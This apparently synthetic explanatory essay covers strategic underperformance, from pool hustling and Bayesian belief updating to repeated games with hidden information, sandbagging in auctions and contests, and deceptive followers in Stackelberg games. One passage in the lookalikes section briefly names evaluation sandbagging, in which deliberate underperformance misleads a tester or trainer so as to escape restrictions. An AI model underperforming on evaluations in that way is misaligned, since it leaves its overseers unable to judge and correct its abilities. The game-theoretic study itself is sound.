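# Losing early on purpose: how agents underperform to mislead an opponent's model of them

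## What it means to lose on purpose to an opponent who is learning

Strategic underperformance is deliberately playing below one's ability to influence what someone else believes or does. The familiar example is the pool hustler, who plays a stranger for a beer or a few dollars, misses easy shots, and loses. Once the stranger feels sure of winning, the hustler raises the bet and plays properly. In *Pool Hustling 101*, Eisenberg (2012) recalls hustling as a significant source of income from age 15 through college.

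The same trick can be used in games other than pool, and the players don't have to be human. It requires a player who underperforms (the deceiver), an opponent whose beliefs the deceiver is trying to shape (the target), and some thrown games, which are games or rounds that the deceiver deliberately loses or plays worse than she could. Archibald worked on the problem in *Skill and billiards* (2011), after building CueCard, the program that won the 2008 computational pool tournament. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses the "pool shark" as an everyday example of a more general model, in which a player behaves one way for a while to shape an opponent's expectations and then switches.

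Three questions follow. When does losing early benefit an agent? Do AI agents do it? And should it be called reward hacking (scoring well on a reward as written while failing to do what its designer wanted), a form of sandbagging (hiding one's strength), or something else?

### Taking the hustle apart

The hustle has five parts: a series of games, an ability the target can't see, a target who judges that ability from results, early losses that leave the hustler worse off, and a later chance to profit.

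In an invented example, a stranger in a pool hall is one of two types, strong or weak. A player's type is the hidden fact about her that the opponent is trying to infer, which here is her skill. A strong type who tries beats the target in 80% of games, and a weak type in 40%. The target starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If the stranger offered him a $100 game at this point, he should refuse, because he would gain $20 on average against a weak player but lose $60 against a strong one, for an expected loss of $20.

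Instead they play three $5 games and he wins all of them. He then revises his belief by Bayesian updating, multiplying each type's starting probability by the chance that this type would have produced these results, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. A strong player who is trying to win loses three in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and a weak player does so with probability 0.216. The probability that she is strong therefore drops from one half to 0.008/0.224, which is under 4%. He now expects to gain about $17 on average from the $100 game, so he takes it.

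His arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that the stranger was trying. She is a strong player who lost $15 on purpose in the small games, and she now expects to win $60 in the big one. If she had tried in the small games, she would have expected to win $9 from them, but about nine times in ten the results would have put him off the big game. Honest play is therefore worth only about $15 to her in total, compared with $45 for the hustle.

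Now remove the parts one at a time. With a single game there is no later game in which the target's mistake could matter, so a thrown game is just lost money. (By the same logic, a hustler who knows which game is the last never throws that one.)

A player can mislead an opponent about her ability only if the opponent doesn't already know it. Rudolf Wanderone, the travelling hustler better known as Minnesota Fats, became too famous to hustle effectively, according to the television channel History. But a player whose ability is known can still have a reason to throw games. Zhang (2024), in *Pool Math*, imagines two players who both know which of them is better and who play for money indefinitely, with the loser of each game choosing the next stake, from $0 to $100. The better player always picks $100 after a loss. If the weaker player picks a small enough stake after his own losses, she does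 well to throw that game so that she can set the next stake. If she wins a fraction q of the games she tries to win, the break-even stake is 100 × (2q − 1)/(2q + 1) dollars. At q = 0.75 that is $20, and she throws any game for which he sets a lower stake. The rule about stakes is her only reason to lose, and neither player holds a false belief at any point.

The target also has to learn from results and change his behavior accordingly. If he would make the same decision about the $100 game whatever happened beforehand, the hustler has no reason to lose to him first. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a version of this for opponents who predict from past play. If one of the opponent's actions is strictly dominant, meaning that it is better for him than any alternative whatever the other player does, he chooses it after every possible history, so the other player gains nothing by misleading him.

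The early cost belongs on the list even though any hustler would be glad to lose for free. Nobody has much reason to win a game with no stakes, so a sensible target learns little from the result. Giving up $5 makes the loss more persuasive. The cost also has to stay small relative to the later prize. If the final game above were for $20, she would expect to win $12 from it, less than the $15 she gave away.

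Losing on purpose also makes sense only if there is a later prize. In a Time report from a pool championship, the veteran hustler Luther Lassiter complained that "Nobody gambles any more", and pool halls were hiring "knockers" to protect their patrons from hustlers. That left tournaments, which pay for winning and give players little reason to look bad first.

### The game theory, in one table

A repeated game is a series of rounds between the same players. The table below, from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), describes one round. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

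| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other player is doing. Player 2's best response is Left if player 1 plays Up, and Right if player 1 plays Down. Player 1 gets exactly 1 more from Up than from Down in either column. So player 1 plays Up, player 2 anticipates this and plays Left, and each gets 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

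Player 1 could do better if she could commit to a strategy in advance. Suppose she commits to Down and player 2 knows it. He answers Right, and she gets 2 instead of 1. She can do better still with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each choice. If she commits to Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, Right is still his best response, and her average is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Down falls towards one half, her average approaches 2.5. This limit is her Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy, possibly random, to which the other player best-responds. Conitzer points out that the commitment has to be real. If she only says that she will play Down, she gains by switching to Up afterwards, and player 2 knows it.

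When the game is repeated, she can also make player 2 expect Down by playing it. Each Down gets her 1 less than Up would, whatever he does, so it is a small deliberate loss. But she gains 2 whenever he plays Right instead of Left. Suppose he counts her past moves, best-responds to whichever she has played more often, and chooses Left when the counts are level. If she plays Down for 50 rounds and then Up for 50, she gets nothing in the first round, 2 in each of the next 49, and 3 in each of the last 50, for a total of 248. Playing Up throughout would get her 100.

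Deception earned her slightly less than the announced mixture would have, which was just under 250. Ahmadi and colleagues build this comparison into their definitions. They count a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy as honest, even though its randomness keeps the opponent guessing about the next move. They define the deception bonus as what the best misleading sequence of moves earns above the Stackelberg value over the whole match, which is a much stricter test than beating the equilibrium payoff.

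Conitzer's game is general-sum, meaning that the two payoffs needn't cancel and some outcomes are better for both players than others. Pool for money is zero-sum, because every dollar that one player wins the other loses. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in two-player zero-sum games with mixed strategies, the most that player 1 can guarantee herself on average equals the least to which player 2 can hold her. This amount is called the value of the game. In matching pennies, one player wins a penny if two coins show the same face, and the other wins it if they differ. The value is zero, and either player can secure it on average by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Conitzer notes that the Stackelberg value equals the guaranteed value in zero-sum games, so a player neither gains nor loses by announcing her strategy.

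Thrown games can't hurt a target who knows the game and sticks to the strategy that maximizes his guaranteed payoff, because that strategy ignores past play. When the hustler's skill is hidden, the target no longer knows exactly which game he is in. But Archibald derives a "hustle-proof" strategy for repeated zero-sum games that guarantees a player as much as he could have guaranteed if he had known his opponent's skill.

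### What the target is doing wrong

Losing on purpose works because opponents often try to do better than the result they could guarantee themselves. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe how builders of game-playing programs moved beyond worst-case play because real opponents have limitations, and a program that exploits them can beat the worst-case result. To exploit a weakness, a player first has to detect it, which requires an opponent model, meaning whatever the player uses to predict the other player. In their account, a model takes in some of the history of play and returns a prediction, such as the opponent's next action or type. The pool-hall target kept a probability over types, and the target in Conitzer's game kept a count of past moves. A model can also be a rating or a neural network trained on old matches.

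Albrecht and Stone observe that early modelling methods assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed, to avoid the added complexity of tracking changes. A hustler exploits that assumption by deliberately showing a weakness for her target to find. When he changes his play to profit from it, he gives up his guaranteed payoff.

A target can also learn too poorly to be worth misleading. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to predict opponents' actions. Its predictions improved when the researchers told it the opponent's type and parameter settings, and became less accurate when it had to infer the opponent from history. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, also made better predictions and choices when they gave it correct beliefs about the opponent, but keeping its own notes on the interaction did not consistently improve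 its forecasts. A model that infers little from past play is harder to mislead with deliberate losses, but if it were the deceiver, it would also struggle to check whether its deception was working.

The deceiver has to decide when to use her full skill. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe this as a trade-off between exploiting private information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage. Each shot she plays at full strength brings in money but also reveals a little of her skill.

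An AI agent can face this trade-off even if nobody programmed it to deceive. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent towards behaviour that collects more of it. Whether losing a game on purpose can increase the reward depends on whether the designers add it up over a single game or a whole match. Over a whole match, a lost game that leads to several easy wins can raise the total. But if each game is scored separately and nothing carries over to the next, throwing a game only lowers the score, and training discourages it.

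How an agent finds such a sequence depends on what it knows about the target. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) covers an "optimizer" that knows the other player's payoffs and exact learning rule, and plans ahead against that rule. In a zero-sum game from *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), one player doesn't know which of two payoff tables applies and infers it from the other's moves. The other player predicts how her moves will affect that inference and plans them to maximise her own reward.

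### Lookalikes

In ordinary speech, people use the same names for several other ways of losing or looking weak. We can distinguish most of them from the hustle by asking whom the player misleads and what she gains from it.

UC Davis' *Success Is Not Just How You Play Your Cards* describes how a poker player with a strong hand may bet small to look weak and keep the pot growing. This misleads her opponents about her cards, not about how well she plays, and she collects in the same hand without having to lose anything first.

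Teams sometimes lose to get an easier draw. At the 2012 Olympics, officials ejected four women's doubles badminton pairs for losing on purpose to secure better pairings in the knockout stage. The crowd booed them as they played, so they probably fooled no one. The incentive came from tournament rules that gave the loser an easier path, much as a draft that gives the worst team an early pick can reward a bad season. As in Zhang's game, the benefit of losing came from the result and didn't depend on what anyone believed.

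Deliberately lowering one's rating to enter a weaker section of a tournament is a more closely related tactic. It does create a false belief about the player's strength, but the organisers hold that belief, and the player profits by beating opponents who may never have seen the thrown games. Underperforming on a test, or evaluation sandbagging, misleads a tester or trainer instead of a rival, and the reward is whatever a low score brings, such as escaping a restriction.

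An agent that is exploring can score as badly as one that is losing on purpose. The explorer risks losing with an unfamiliar move in order to learn something itself, whereas a deceiver loses to make its opponent's information less reliable.

Strong chess players of the 18th and 19th centuries often gave a handicap, starting without a pawn or a rook to induce weaker players to bet. Their aim was commercial, rather like the hustler's, but the opponent could see the handicap. A parent who quietly lets a child win is harder to classify. The parent plays below ability to affect what the child feels and perhaps believes, so the broad definition of strategic underperformance arguably fits, but there is no later game in which the parent profits from having lost.

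A loss can also come from plain weakness, and a good hustler wants people to believe that it did. Missed shots and lost games look the same whether the player is weak or losing on purpose. To show that a player or a program threw a game, an observer needs evidence that it could have done better at the time and that it lost because of what the loss would lead the target to believe.

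## Hiding skill from an opponent who updates beliefs

When a target watches a stranger lose, how much he infers about her skill depends on whether he thinks she might have lost on purpose. A trusting target assumes that everyone tries to win, while a suspicious one knows that strong players sometimes throw games and takes this into account. Even when both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the hustler in the example below earns five times as much from the trusting target.

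### A hustle in two games

This example is purely illustrative. A player is strong or weak with equal probability, and only she knows which. When she tries, the strong type beats the target 80% of the time and the weak type 30%. Game 1 is for 1 unit of money. The target then decides whether to play game 2 for 10 units, and if he wants to play, she must accept. (Without that rule a weak player would turn game 2 down, because she loses money on it, and anyone who agreed to play would give herself away as strong.)

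Game 2 is the last, so both types try to win it. Against a strong player the target wins 20% of the time and loses 80%, for an average loss of 6 units. Against a weak player he gains 4 on average. If he thinks she is strong with probability p, he expects 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p from game 2, so he accepts when p is below 0.4. At the start p is 0.5, so he would refuse.

A strong player who is trying loses game 1 with probability 0.2, and a weak one with probability 0.7. If she loses, a trusting target puts the probability that she is strong at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.22, and accepts game 2. If she wins, he puts it at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73, and refuses.

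If the strong type plays honestly, game 1 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her. One time in five she loses it anyway and gets to play game 2, which is worth 6. That chance adds 1.2, for a total of 1.8. If she throws game 1 instead, she loses 1 unit but always gets to play game 2, for a total of 5.0.

Throwing game 1 is worthwhile only if the stake in game 2 is large enough. Losing on purpose lowers her expected result by 1.6 units, from an average win of 0.6 to a certain loss of 1. It also raises her chance of getting game 2 from 20% to 100%. If game 2 is for S units, it is worth 0.6S to her, so the added chance of playing it is worth 0.8 × 0.6S = 0.48S. This exceeds 1.6 when S is above about 3.3.

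The weak type isn't tempted to underperform. If the target thinks she is weak, he offers her a game she expects to lose, so she tries as hard as she can in game 1.

### The same hustle against a suspicious target

If the target knows that a strong player may throw game 1, she can't throw it every time. If she did, every strong player and 70% of weak players would lose game 1, so after a loss the target would estimate the probability that she is strong at 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.59. He would refuse game 2, and she would have lost a unit for nothing. But she can't always play honestly either, because he would then go back to treating a loss as evidence of weakness, and she would want to throw the game.

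In equilibrium both of them have to randomise, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent. Let t be the probability that the strong type throws game 1. She loses with probability t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.8t. The target is indifferent about game 2 when his belief after a loss is exactly 0.4:

(0.2 + 0.8t) / (0.9 + 0.8t) = 0.4, which gives t = 1/3.

After a win he puts "strong" at 0.64 and still refuses.

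Let a be the probability that he accepts game 2 after a loss. Honest play earns the strong type 0.6 + 0.2 × 6a, and throwing earns her −1 + 6a. Both equal 1.0 when a = 1/3.

The table gives each player's average total over the two games. The target's figure averages over the two types he might be facing.

| | Strong player | Weak player | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can throw a game, and the target knows it | 1.8 | −3.2 | 0.7 |
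| The strong type throws game 1, and the target trusts her | 5.0 | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| The strong type may throw, and the target knows it | 1.0 | −1.3 | 0.2 |

Against a suspicious target, the strong player would earn more, 1.8, if she were unable to throw games, because the target would then believe her honest losses. She would gladly promise to try in game 1, but a hustler would make the same promise. The weak player gains from the suspicion because the target accepts her offer of game 2 less often.

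Raising the second stake, S, doesn't help the strong player either. The target accepts after a loss with probability 3.3/S, so if game 2 is for 100 units, he accepts about one time in thirty and her total is still 1.0. A trusting target would have given her 59. The suspicious target can't tell which losses were real, so he protects himself by accepting so rarely that losing on purpose earns her no more than playing honestly.

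A strong player may lose on purpose even when it earns her no extra profit, so an observer who finds that she throws a third of her games can't infer that this earns her more than trying to win. The large profits come from opponents who don't expect her to lose on purpose.

### Many rounds and one informed player

Two games are too few to show how long a player should keep a secret. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the standard theory of that problem in the 1960s, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts.

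Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the model. One of several payoff tables, or states, is chosen at random, and only player 1 learns which. The players then play that zero-sum game repeatedly. After each round, both see the two moves, but player 2 doesn't see the payoff, which could reveal the state. Both players care about their average payoff over a very long series of rounds.

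Here are player 1's payoffs in one of the basic examples, with each state equally likely. Player 2 gets the negative of each number.

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1's obvious plan is to play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. This earns her an average of 1/2 in the first round, whichever column player 2 picks. But he can infer the state from her move. In every later round he plays Right in state a and Left in state b, so she gets 0.

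Alternatively, she can ignore what she knows and toss a coin each round to choose between Top and Bottom. Player 2 then learns nothing, and she averages 1/4 per round for as long as the game lasts. The two plans give her the same total after two rounds, and ignoring the information gives her more from the third round onwards.

When she ignores what she knows about the state, she plays Bottom half the time in state a, even though it gives her a payoff of zero whatever player 2 does. Those rounds resemble thrown games because she passes up any chance of a payoff so that her moves don't reveal the state.

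In a short series she can do better by hiding her information at first and using it at the end. If she tosses a coin in the first nine of ten rounds and plays the right row in the tenth, she earns 9/4 + 1/2 = 2.75 on average. Tossing a coin throughout would earn 2.5, and open play only 0.5. A hustler also waits until the end to use a hidden advantage, but in an endless series a single round makes no difference to the average per round.

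In this example, Player 2 starts at even odds and is right to stay there, so he never holds a false belief. Player 1 profits by keeping him ignorant, whereas the pool hustler profits by making a trusting target believe something false.

### How much to reveal

Player 1 can also reveal part of what she knows. To find the best amount to reveal, let p be the probability that player 2 assigns to state a, and let u(p) be the value of the one-round game in which neither player knows the state and both assign probability p to state a. Player 1 earns u(p) per round if she ignores her information. In the example above, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds.

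If she lets her moves depend on the state, player 2's belief shifts. She can choose where it goes, within one limit: the possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the old one. Suppose she wants him to end up at belief pₛ with probability λₛ. She picks a signal s at random, choosing it with probability λₛpₛ/p when the state is a and λₛ(1 − pₛ)/(1 − p) when it is b. Once he has seen the signal, she ignores her information from then on and earns u(pₛ) per round. The best she can do this way is

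cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where the weights λₛ are non-negative, Σ λₛ = 1 and Σ λₛ pₛ = p.

This is the concavification of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Its graph has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u from one end to the other. The string lies on the graph of u where that graph bulges upwards, and runs straight across the gap where it sags. Aumann and Maschler proved that the height of the string at the starting belief is the value of the infinitely repeated game.

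So the shape of u determines whether she should hide or reveal:

- **u is concave.** The string lies on the graph everywhere, and she should reveal nothing. This is the case in the example above.
- **u is convex.** She should reveal everything. Renault gives an example with u(p) = −p(1 − p), in which each state has one row that loses nothing. She plays that row, player 2 learns the state, and the knowledge is useless to him. Ignoring the state would cost her 1/4 per round at even odds.
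- **u bulges in some places and sags in others.** She may do best to reveal a little.

Renault's example of partial revelation has three columns:

| | State a: Left | State a: Middle | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Middle | State b: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

When the two states are equally likely, player 1 can secure only 0 by revealing the state, because player 2 then plays Middle in state a and Left in state b. Ignoring the state also secures only 0, because he then plays Right. Her best plan is to choose a row at random once and play it forever. In state a she picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state b she swaps these probabilities. When player 2 sees Top, the probability he assigns to state a rises to 3/4. Top then gives her an expected payoff of 3,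 1 or 1, depending on his column, so she secures 1 per round. Bottom works the same way with the states swapped. She picks the row that points to the wrong state a quarter of the time, much as the strong pool player throws one game in three, so player 2 can't be sure of the state.

Player 1 can't do better than the string if player 2 updates his belief after every round and plays the best strategy for the average game at that belief. She then earns more than u only by using her information, which moves his belief, and his belief can't keep moving by much. With two equally likely states, the average change in belief per round over T rounds, added up over both states, is at most 1/√T, which is 0.1 over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. Eventually she is playing almost as if she didn't know the state, and she earns no more than u at whatever belief he has settled on.

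This argument holds only if player 2 knows her strategy, since he can't update correctly otherwise. His belief is then a martingale, so its expected value tomorrow equals its value today, and she can't shift it in her favour on average.

The two pool targets differ in this respect. The suspicious target's belief in "strong" after game 1 is 0.4 with probability 7/12 and 0.64 with probability 5/12, which averages 0.5, his starting belief. The trusting target applies the formula for honest play to a player who always throws when she is strong. His belief averages about 0.30 after game 1, although half the players he meets are strong, and the hustler profits from that gap.

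The model is a long way from a pool hall in other respects. The stake is the same in every round, and player 2 can't walk away. Later work has relaxed some of the other assumptions:

- **The hidden state can change.** Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019), in *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, study a state that switches at random, as a player's form might. In the original model she can do all her revealing in the first round. When the state changes, old information goes stale and player 2's belief drifts back towards the long-run odds, so she typically alternates between phases of hiding and phases of revealing.
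- **Every round can bring a new target.** Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, finds that the concavification result still holds if each newcomer sees all past moves perfectly. If newcomers see past moves only imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn strictly more than she could from a single long-term opponent. That fits the travelling hustler, who does best where nobody has heard of her.
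- **There can be two targets at once.** In an example from *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021), the informed player should hide her information in one game and partly reveal it in the other. The hidden states are perfectly correlated, so the signal she sends in one game informs her opponent in the other. Playing each game as she would on its own no longer secures the sum of their separate values.
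- **The players can care about something other than the long-run average.** Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *Tail-Measurable Payoffs*, show that concavification still gives the most the informed player can guarantee under a wider class of payoff rules. But the game may then have no value, because the uninformed player may be unable to hold her to that amount.

Finding the best strategy in a particular game is a separate problem from proving that strategy's value. As late as 2008, Gilpin and Sandholm wrote that algorithms for finding optimal strategies in these games had not been studied.

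A player can also profit from private information that gives her no lasting advantage. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* covers games in which u is zero at every belief, so ignoring the information earns nothing. The informed player can still profit by using it, but each use reveals some of it to her opponent. Her total winnings grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so her average per round shrinks towards zero.

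Outside zero-sum games, the question becomes whether one type would gain by copying another. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* studies strategies that give each player, after every history, at least what they could secure alone, and that leave neither type of informed player wanting to mimic the other. When the players are patient, the payoffs from these strategies are close to the full set of Nash equilibrium payoffs.

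### Contestants who feign weakness

A pool hustler wants her target to bet more money. In a fight over a fixed prize, a strong contestant instead wants her rival to put in little effort. She can scare him off, or let him think that a small effort will be enough.

Hörner and Sahuguet (2007), in *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, find both tactics in one equilibrium. Two bidders compete for an object, and each knows only their own valuation of it. Bidder 1 opens with either zero or a fixed "jump bid". Bidder 2 can respond to a jump bid by matching it or quitting. If Bidder 2 quits, Bidder 1 gets the object. Otherwise, each submits one sealed bid, and the higher bid wins. In the main version, both bidders pay what they bid even if they lose, so the auction resembles a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign.

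In Hörner and Sahuguet's worked example, bidder 1 has a high valuation of 1 in eight cases out of ten, and an intermediate or low valuation in one case each. Bidder 2 values the object at 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the jump bid is 0.1. In equilibrium, the low type opens with nothing. The intermediate type bluffs by always making the jump bid and giving up if bidder 2 matches it. The high type makes the jump bid seven times in eight. Otherwise it opens with nothing, which Hörner and Sahuguet call sandbagging.

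An opening bid of zero lowers bidder 2's belief that he faces the high type from 0.8 to 0.5, so he bids more cautiously. The high type can then win for certain by bidding 0.7, for a profit of 0.3. In a single-round auction, she would have needed to bid 0.865 to be certain of winning. If she makes the jump bid instead, bidder 2 quits 40% of the time. When he matches it, he knows she is probably strong, and the bidding becomes so competitive that she gains nothing more. Her average profit is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, the same as when she opens with zero.

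The high type has to mix jump bids with openings of nothing, for the same reason that the pool player has to mix. If she always made the jump bid, Bidder 2 would conclude from an opening of nothing that he wasn't facing the high type. He would then bid so little that the high type would want to open with nothing.

The high type is indifferent between the two openings, but she earns 0.3, compared with 0.135 in another equilibrium in which bidder 1 always opens with nothing. In the pool example, the chance to throw a game hurt the strong player relative to facing a target who could rely on her to try. If the target had learned nothing from game 1, he would have refused game 2, and she would have earned only 0.6, less than her equilibrium 1.0.

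Hörner and Sahuguet's result depends on bidder 2 bidding harder when he thinks his rival is strong. Sandbagging can't work in a second-price auction, where only the winner pays and the price is the loser's bid, because each bidder can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to him, whatever he believes about the other. It also fails if bidder 2 bids last, since he then sees how much he needs to beat. If the jump bid is large enough, bidder 1 stops mixing. She uses it only when her valuation is high, and bidder 2 always quits in response. At still larger sizes, she never uses it.

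A low opening bid is also a milder sacrifice than a thrown game, because it doesn't settle who gets the object. Bidder 1 gives up only the chance of a quick, cheap win. But sandbagging hurts others too. In the worked example, it lowers the seller's expected revenue from about 0.71 to 0.62. In the more general model, it hurts first bidders with low valuations. They want their rivals to believe they are weak, but high-valuation bidders who open low make that harder to believe and push up the later bids. The weak pool player, by contrast, gained from having hustlers around, since she wanted the target to stay away from game 2.

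In a series of separate contests, a strong player can lose an early one by holding back. Münster (2009), in *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information*, assumes that the same contestants meet more than once and can see how much effort the others put in. He finds that high-ability contestants sometimes put in little effort early on so that opponents will think they have little ability. He calls this a ratchet effect, a term from the economics of employment. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2008) defines it as a principal using information from an agent's early actions against the agent later. For instance, a worker who expects a higher quota after a good month has a reason to work slowly.

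Contestants in Münster's model exert less total effort than they would in two unrelated contests, and they end up better off because they waste less of it competing. An organiser who wanted that effort, such as an employer running a sales competition, would lose out. Sometimes a contestant who values the prize less wins it. In Münster's main version, more effort improves a contestant's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. He finds qualitatively similar behaviour when the highest effort always wins.

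Contestants can also have an incentive to look stronger than they are. In *Repeated Contests with Commitment Types* (Barbieri and Serena, 2025), each contestant might be an automaton that always spends the full value of the prize. Rational contestants imitate the automaton in early rounds so that rivals will fear them later. Nobody feigns weakness, but the model includes no weak type to imitate. Barbieri and Serena note that models where ability or valuation is private, such as Münster's, often have weak players trying to look strong and strong players trying to look weak. They add that none of those models goes beyond two rounds or two contestants. We can therefore learn little from the theory about a contestant who feigns weakness through a long tournament.

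Low early effort doesn't have to involve deception. *Sandbagging*, an article in the *Journal of Sports Economics*, analyses strong players who hold back in the first of two rounds to avoid meeting other strong players in the second. The badminton pairs at the 2012 Olympics also held back to get a better draw.

### A poacher who imitates another

In each of these auctions and contests, the deceiver knows that her rival will respond to what he learns. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a target that publicly commits to its response. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower best-responds. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them by watching how the follower responds. The paper examines what happens if the follower responds as though he had someone else's payoffs.

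Their example has a defender who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is type A or type B with equal probability, depending on black-market prices, and type A gets three times as much for a successful attack on area 1. The payoffs are:

| | Defender | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol 1, attack 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patrol 1, attack 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
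| Patrol 2, attack 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patrol 2, attack 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the defender knows the poacher is type A, it should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then earns 0 from attacking either area. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks area 1, which earns the defender 1/2. If the defender knows the poacher is type B, it should split patrols evenly, which earns it 0.

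The defender could try to learn the poacher's type by patrolling area 1 with probability 3/5 and watching which area he attacks. Type A does best by attacking area 1, and type B by attacking area 2. But if a type A poacher attacks area 2, the defender will mistake him for type B. The defender then splits patrols evenly, and the poacher attacks area 1 and earns an average of 1 instead of 0.

The poacher deliberately accepts an average loss of 0.2 when he makes the misleading attack on area 2, although he could have gained 0.6 by attacking area 1. Gan and colleagues leave out this sacrifice and count only what happens once the defender has settled on a patrol. Including it wouldn't change his choice in this example, because a single round against the even patrol gains him 1, more than the 0.8 he gave up.

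A defender who ignores deception earns 0 against both types. To fix this, Gan and colleagues keep the same two patrols but tilt the even one very slightly towards area 1, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. This lowers the defender's payoff against type B by 0.005. A type A poacher posing as type B would now have to attack area 2, where he would lose 1/3 on average. He does better by behaving as type A, so the defender averages 0.2475.

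The remedy works only because Gan and colleagues assume that an imitator keeps behaving as the other type would, even after the defender has chosen a patrol. A pool hustler, by contrast, stops pretending when the stakes rise. If this poacher could do the same, he would pose as type B during the test, attack area 1 once the defender had switched to the nearly even patrol, and still earn about 1.

Even when the follower imitates consistently, the leader's problem is hard in general. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which a leader who accounts for deception earns 0.5, while one who ignores it can earn arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can find even a reasonable approximation to the best policy in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise over strategies for each type and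 uses only policies under which every follower does best by being truthful.

Being deceived can even help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A follower can get the leader to cooperate by convincingly pretending to prefer mutual cooperation and then acting on that pretended preference. Each then gets −1 instead of −2.

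In all these models, the target considers a list of types the deceiver could be, and the deceiver either hides her type or passes for another. Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish this from their own setting, in which the target just counts past moves and the deceiver needs only to choose the right sequence of moves.

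## Luring an opponent who counts past moves

The target who counted past moves in Conitzer's game did not consider what type of player he faced when forming his expectations. A deceiver who knows the payoffs and such a target's rule can work out his reply to any sequence of moves before the match starts.

### Follow-the-leader

Ahmadi and colleagues call a player count-based if his next move depends only on how often his opponent has played each of her moves. He may randomise, as long as the counts determine the probabilities. Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which in statistics means choosing whatever would have done best on the data so far. In a game, he scores each of his moves by the total it would have earned against all her past moves, then plays the move with the highest score. This rule is also known as follow-the-leader or fictitious play. In the examples below,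 ties go to the leftmost column.

Follow-the-leader works well against an opponent who draws every move from the same fixed distribution. The target wrongly assumes that the deceiver plays this way.

In the limited-memory version, the opponent looks only at the agent's last m moves. With m = 1, he best-responds to her last move. A short memory makes him easier to mislead, because m rounds are enough to replace everything he remembers. In matching pennies, an opponent who remembers every round and has seen a thousand Heads needs to see more than a thousand Tails before he expects Tails, while one who remembers only the last ten rounds needs to see six.

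Against such a target, the deception bonus can be written as a formula:

deception bonus = max Σ u(aₜ, bₜ) − T × S

The maximum is over all sequences of T moves a₁, …, a_T, and u is her payoff. The target's move in round t is bₜ, which depends on the counts before that round. S is the Stackelberg value of a single round.

### Two games, round by round

Ahmadi and colleagues designed the following game to show that taking the best payoff on offer in every round can be a poor plan. Her payoff comes first in each cell. The 10 could be any large number. (They add a sliver to one of the target's payoffs, which changes none of the moves below.)

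| | Target: Left | Target: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver: Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Deceiver: Bottom** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |

Bottom always pays her more than Top. If she plays it every time, the target stays on Left and she earns 1 per round. To get him to play Right, she has to play Top, which pays her nothing. Here is what happens if she alternates:

| Round | Score of Left | Score of Right | He plays | She plays | She earns |
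|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | Top | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Right | Bottom | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Left | Top | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Right | Bottom | 10 |

She gives up 1 in every odd round and collects 10 in every even one, for an average of 5. This resembles a hustle repeated every two rounds, and it earns five times as much as greedy play, but the deception bonus is close to zero. If she had announced that she would toss a coin each round, weighted very slightly towards Top, he would have played Right throughout and she would have averaged almost exactly 5.

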